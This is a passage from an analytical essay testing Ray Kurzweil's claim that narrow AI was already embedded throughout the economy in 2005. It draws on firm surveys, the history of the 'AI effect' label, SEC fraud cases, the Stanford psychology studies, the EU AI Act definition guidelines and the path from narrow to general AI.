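These answers suggest that AI can be widespread without being deeply embedded. A firm could probably lose a tool easily if the tool has not changed its output per worker. But the answers are a poor test of the older AI that Kurzweil had in mind, because the executives were describing changes over three years. A fraud detector that a bank installed in 1998 would have had its effect long before that. A firm can depend completely on a system that has not changed its productivity lately, as most firms depend on electricity.

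The executives expected more from the next three years, predicting on average that AI would raise productivity at their firms by 1.4 percent and cut employment by 0.7 percent. These effects are noticeable but modest for a technology that Kurzweil said the economy already depended on in 2005.

### What firms leave out

Surveys depend on managers knowing what AI their firms use, but Kurzweil argued that people often don't notice the AI they use. If he was right about that, the surveys understate adoption, and low reported rates are weak evidence against his claim.

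The jump from 10 to 17 percent is weaker evidence for this than it looks. The old question asked about production, so a firm that used AI only in marketing correctly answered no. The change mostly shows that the old question was narrow.

The main European survey covers firms with at least ten employees in 32 countries. It asks whether they use any of eight technologies, including speech recognition and image recognition, for any purpose. A manager can therefore report using speech recognition without having to decide whether it is AI.

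The St. Louis Fed economists used the European results to estimate how many American firms use AI for any purpose. In Europe, about five times as many firms use AI for any purpose as use it in production. In early 2025 about 7 percent of American firms reported using AI in production, which implies that about 34 percent used it for some purpose. But when the Census Bureau broadened its own question, it found only 17 percent. Firm size does not explain the gap, because leaving out the smallest American firms makes little difference. The economists suggest that the single general question misses uses that a list of named technologies picks up. Their explanation fits Kurzweil's view, but nobody has shown that American firms divide their AI between production and other work in the same way as European firms, as the 34 percent estimate assumes.

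Managers may also not know, or not count, what their staff do. Worker surveys suggest that 35 to 40 percent of Americans use AI at work, while firm surveys using the old question gave 5 to 7 percent. The St. Louis Fed economists think the narrow question accounts for most of this gap. But there is also a smaller gap within the Census Bureau's own longer questionnaire, in which 23 percent of firms said their workers used AI for tasks and only 18 percent reported using it in a business function. In some firms, then, people were using AI that the firm did not count as part of its operations. Other firms used AI that no worker handled directly, which is closer to what Kurzweil meant by "embedded".

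All of these surveys miss some AI. Nearly every shop that accepts cards benefits from fraud detection, the clearest case of routine use in Kurzweil's catalogue, yet only about 14 percent of retailers said in May 2026 that they used AI. The others were not necessarily wrong, because the bank or card network runs the detector. A survey that asks each firm about its own use will miss AI that reaches an industry through its suppliers, and much of the AI in an economy's infrastructure reaches most firms that way.

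## Does working AI stop being called AI?

The reliability of the surveys depends partly on whether people stop calling AI by that name once it works. Researchers have complained about this since about 1970, but they haven't all meant the same thing.

### Where the idea came from

The best-known version comes from the computer scientist Larry Tesler. Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) made it famous as "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet". Tesler wrote in *CV*, a page on his website, that he had actually said "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet".

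Tesler was describing people who define humanity partly by its intelligence and therefore decide that whatever a machine or an animal can do must not be intelligence. Such people may still call the machine AI. A blog post titled *Intelligence is whatever machines cannot (yet) do* (2024) describes one of them, the entrepreneur Aleks Jakulin, who was impressed by the new language models but insisted they were clearly not intelligent. The misquotation of Tesler is about the name "AI", which is closer to what Kurzweil wrote.

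Pamela McCorduck, who wrote the AI history *Machines Who Think*, described an "odd paradox" in which other fields absorb AI's practical successes and leave AI researchers with only the unsolved problems. Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, also observed that successful AI work tends to become separate disciplines. The philosopher Nick Bostrom said of everyday products in 2006 that "once something becomes useful enough and common enough it's not labelled AI anymore", a remark reprinted in Wikipedia's *AI effect*. These are the impressions of people close to the field, and none of them gave a count of how many techniques had lost the name.

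### Three explanations

Kurzweil's explanation in 1991 and 2005 was that intelligence loses its magic once people see how it works. In the book, he compared AI's critics to the client who hears Sherlock Holmes's reasoning and tells him there was nothing in it after all. If he is right, techniques should lose the name "AI" one at a time, as people come to understand them, and any technique that nobody understands should keep it. Techniques that lose the name should not get it back, because people don't forget how they work.

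In his 2002 reply to James, he gave a different reason: "AI" is too broad to be informative. A company that sells fraud detectors calls them fraud detectors because a buyer would learn about as little from "AI" as from "computer science". If he is right, firms should prefer the specific name whether the field is doing well or badly, and the explanation doesn't require anyone to have changed their mind about whether the product is intelligent.

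The other possible explanation is stigma. After the AI winter, the term "AI" was bad for business, so firms and researchers avoided it. If stigma was the reason, they would also have avoided the term for techniques that did not work yet, and would have gone back to it once the field's reputation recovered.

Stigma is the explanation best supported by the historical record. In *Between the Booms*, published in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh writes that corporate development teams could no longer expect the AI name to win them resources, and that some carried on under other names. In the 1990s the industry rebranded the basic idea of expert systems as "business logic". Attendance at AI conferences fell from a peak in 1986 to a low in about 1999. The computer scientist Alan Mackworth told Boyd in 2005 that "people were embarrassed to call themselves AI researchers".

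Neural networks, which learn by adjusting the strengths of connections between simple simulated neurons, fit poorly with the lost-magic explanation. Haigh recounts that they were on the agenda when researchers founded AI in the 1950s but had vanished from AI textbooks by the 1980s. The field's leaders had dropped them because they thought the approach had failed, the reverse of what Kurzweil described. When neural networks later began to work, their developers usually promoted them as machine learning or deep learning, partly because "AI" still carried a stigma.

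One of Haigh's cases fits none of the explanations. In the 1970s the Pentagon's research agency classed its speech recognition programme as AI, while IBM did not consider its own speech research AI. This was before the AI winter and before either programme had produced a product. Sometimes the label depended on which institution was doing the work. An essay in The American Scholar similarly argues that new software often passes for AI at first because the institution behind it has "AI" in its title.

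### The label returns

The clearest test came in the 2010s, when companies started using the term "AI" again. IBM branded Watson, its quiz-playing system, as AI in 2011. A year later, a neural network called AlexNet easily beat its rivals in an image recognition contest, and investors rushed into machine learning. Image and speech recognition, which Kurzweil had listed among the fields no longer called AI, are now standard examples of it, and the US Census Bureau asked firms about both as types of AI.

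This counts against the view that a technique permanently stops being called AI once it works. Kurzweil could reply that nobody fully understands large neural networks, so they still seem magical. That may explain why people call chatbots AI, but not why they also started calling much simpler programs AI again.

By 2024 some firms were claiming to use AI that they did not have. That March the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) announced settlements with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, which paid a combined $400,000 in penalties. Delphia had told the public that its AI used clients' data to predict which companies would do well, and the SEC found that it had no such capability. In April 2025 federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of a shopping app called Nate, with defrauding investors. Saniger had raised more than $40 million by saying that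 AI completed customers' purchases. According to the indictment, workers in the Philippines were completing them by hand.

These prosecutions fit the idea that firms use the word "AI" when its reputation is good and avoid it when it is bad, since firms have little reason to fake a label that hurts sales. They fit less well with the idea that "AI" is too broad to be worth using, although a vague word does suit someone who wants to exaggerate. The software engineer David Parnas complained in Communications of the ACM that sellers claim to put AI even in washing machines, and that in more than fifty years he had not heard a scientific definition of it. A few prosecutions can't show how common exaggeration is, but they do show that by the 2020s firms had a commercial reason to use the label rather than avoid it.

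If stigma was the main reason much working AI went by other names in 2005, Kurzweil was right about the naming but wrong to treat it as a permanent feature of how people see intelligence.

### The Stanford experiments

Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin, psychologists at Stanford University, tested an idea close to Tesler's original remark. They ran five studies, with 5,111 participants in total, on whether news about AI changes people's idea of what makes them human. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) describes the main studies.

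Santoro and Monin listed 20 human attributes. Ten were abilities that AI shares, such as using logic, using language and recognising faces. The other ten, such as having a sense of humour, being moral and feeling love, seemed distinctively human. To check the list, they asked 200 people how capable humans and AI were on each attribute. The respondents rated humans higher on all 20, but only slightly higher on the shared ones.

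In the main experiment, half of about 800 participants read an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" and the other half read one about the remarkable attributes of trees. They then rated how essential each of the 20 attributes is to being human. Those who had read about AI gave the distinctively human attributes higher ratings. Later studies checked whether participants were just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted, and whether reading about any human-like thing would have the same effect. In the last study, a brief mention of advances in AI was enough to produce the shift. Simmons reports the direction of the shift but not its size, so it is hard to judge how much it would matter outside a laboratory.

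Santoro and Monin had also expected people to downgrade the attributes humans share with AI, but people who had read about AI considered logic as essential to being human as people who had not. This counts slightly against Tesler's remark, which suggests that people disown an ability once a machine has it.

The studies provide almost no evidence about the label, even though Santoro and Monin named their result the "AI Effect". Participants were not asked what counts as AI, and readers of the article were told that the systems in it were AI. The studies do suggest that people may belittle machines out of a wish to feel special, but this motive may fade with familiarity. Santoro and Monin have asked whether people who routinely use AI tools still feel threatened by advances in AI. If they don't, the motive can hardly explain why people don't think of a heart-trace reader as AI.

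### Calculators and automatic landing

The strongest objection to Kurzweil's claim is that his definition of narrow AI is too broad, since it includes the pocket calculator. AI Myths' *Superintelligence is coming soon* describes calculators as "a form of narrow superintelligence". But a calculator beats people mostly on speed, and Wilks (2019), a veteran of AI research on language, found it hard to connect speed itself with any advance in a program's intelligence.

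Automatic landing is a more serious example because landing had required a trained pilot. Radio beams mark the path to the runway. The autopilot measures how far the aircraft has drifted from the path, moves the controls to reduce the error, and repeats until touchdown. A British airliner landed this way with passengers aboard in 1965. The method came from control engineering, the study of systems that correct themselves through feedback, not from AI research.

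If calculators and autopilots count as AI, the claim that AI was in every industry is almost impossible to refute, because a counterexample would have to be an industry that used neither calculators nor automatic controls. Kurzweil also could not use the claim to show that the field had recovered by 2005, because it would already have been true by the 1970s, before the AI winter began.

The best reply is to count only techniques that came out of AI research, whatever people call them now. It is fair to credit a field with what it produced, just as we credit physics with the transistor. Many of the techniques Kurzweil described meet this standard, including expert systems and Bayesian networks. Bayesian networks combine many uncertain pieces of evidence into one probability. The AI researcher Judea Pearl developed them in the 1980s, and Kurzweil said they made his own spam filter work.

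This rule excludes the calculator and the autopilot and makes the claim refutable, but it also weakens some of Kurzweil's other examples. He listed character recognition, speech recognition and machine vision among the fields "spun off" from AI. Haigh cites the historian Aaron Mendon-Plasek, who argues that pattern recognition had always been a largely separate research community, with much of its work done in engineering schools. Commercial speech recognition owes a great deal to the IBM group that did not consider its work AI. At least some of the credit for these successes belongs to statistics and electrical engineering.

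Dropping the label can also be the right response to new knowledge. The philosopher Mihai Nadin (2023) has argued that relabelling may reflect a real conceptual distinction and not just prejudice against machines. In *Reframing the "AI Effect"*, Bailey suggests separating problems that require strong AI from those that don't, and points out that people can misclassify a problem. Many people once thought that only a generally intelligent machine could beat the world chess champion, until a specialised program did it and showed that chess didn't require strong AI. Someone who then stopped regarding chess as proof of intelligence was correcting a mistake rather than moving the goalposts.

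### A legal test

The European Union's AI Act applies only to AI, so it needs a boundary between AI and other software. *The Commission publishes guidelines on AI system definition* (European Commission, 2025) announced guidance on that boundary in February 2025. The full text, *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (European Commission, 2025), is dated July. Its central requirement is that a system infer how to produce its outputs, either by learning from data or by reasoning from knowledge that people have encoded. Software that only carries out fixed instructions does not qualify, which excludes the calculator and probably the 1965 autopilot.

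The table applies the guidelines to three of Kurzweil's examples and to a classical chess program.

| System | Does it qualify? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud detector trained on past transactions | Yes | The Commission gives this as an example of AI |
| Heart-trace (ECG) reader | Depends on the design | A program that learned from labelled traces qualifies; one that applies fixed thresholds probably does not |
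| Ohio State's checker for doctors' orders | Probably | The Commission counts early medical expert systems as AI, but also mentions "non-AI" expert systems in medical devices |
| Chess program using minimax search | No | The Commission treats it as a "classical heuristic" that applies preset rules |

A minimax program lists its possible moves, the opponent's replies, its own next moves and so on, and scores the positions at the end. It then picks the move that leaves it best off against the opponent's best play. Chess was one of the first problems AI researchers worked on, and Kurzweil described this kind of search in a section called "AI's Toolkit". The exclusion is also hard to reconcile with another paragraph of the guidelines, which lists "search and optimisation methods" among AI techniques. Privacy World's *Understanding the Scope of Artificial Intelligence (AI) System Definition* (2025)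 had already reported the exclusion in May, so it was not a late addition.

Some software speeds up or approximates standard optimisation methods. In its guidance, the European Commission also suggests that if people have used such a system "in consolidated manner for many years", that may indicate that it is only basic data processing. A long-established scheduling program might no longer be called AI for this reason, which is very close to what Kurzweil complains about. But the Commission does not apply the idea to every system, since it gives the spam filter as an example of AI despite its long and familiar use.

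The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the definition means. The day after they first appeared, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties complained about them in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025). The guidelines are meant to determine which products to regulate, not which field deserves credit. Still, they show that fraud detection, Kurzweil's clearest case, would count as AI even under a much stricter definition than his, while several of his other cases would be in doubt.

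### From narrow to strong AI

Kurzweil expected engineers to get from working systems to strong AI by refining their methods, inventing new algorithms and combining them, so that AI programs would handle broader subjects more flexibly. He had combined methods on a small scale in his own speech recognition work. Several programs, some using linguists' rules and some trained on recorded speech, each tried to recognise the words, and another program learned how much weight to give each result. He pointed out that the brain also has hundreds of specialised regions, none of which reaches human level by itself. But he put most emphasis on copying the brain directly, and expected detailed models of all its regions by the late 2020s.

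In *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, calls it a fallacy to put narrow and general intelligence on a single scale, so that any advance on a narrow task counts as a first step toward general intelligence. She borrows a comparison from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, whose brother likened such claims to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward the moon. O'Reilly's *What is Artificial Intelligence?* notes that the champion chess computer Deep Blue and the champion Go program AlphaGo can't play each other's games.

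Developers built general-purpose models in a way that Kurzweil did not describe. They trained very large neural networks to predict the next piece of text in a huge, varied collection of writing, then trained them further to follow instructions. A single network could then translate, summarise, write programs and answer questions. Developers achieved this without combining separate programs for each task or needing a map of the brain. The simulated neurons are loosely based on biology, but that idea is decades older than the brain scans Kurzweil was counting on.

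Kurzweil was far off about how computers would come to handle language. He wrote that no simple trick, "short of fully mastering the principles of human intelligence", would let a computer converse convincingly. He also expected translation to be one of the last tasks on which machines would compete with people. Language models now converse convincingly and compete with human translators, though their makers have not mastered those principles. He came closer when he predicted that future AI would educate itself from the knowledge people were putting online.

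Mitchell's objection applies well to Deep Blue, which did little to bring about general-purpose models, but less well to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. She thought people had wrongly hailed GPT-3 as a step toward general intelligence, but its successors became some of the most capable general models. Narrow work on translation also contributed to general models. Haigh notes that it inspired the attention mechanism, which modern language models rely on to pick out the relevant parts of their input.

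Some narrow systems were therefore steps toward general AI, but most of Kurzweil's entries on industry were about other systems. The closest example in his catalogue is a translation program by Franz Josef Och of the University of Southern California, which learned from millions of words of translated text without hand-written grammar. Kurzweil gave it two paragraphs, and it was still a research system. The fraud detectors and factory planners that businesses were using contributed much less to general AI, so even a complete count of them in 2005 would have been a poor guide to how soon it would arrive.
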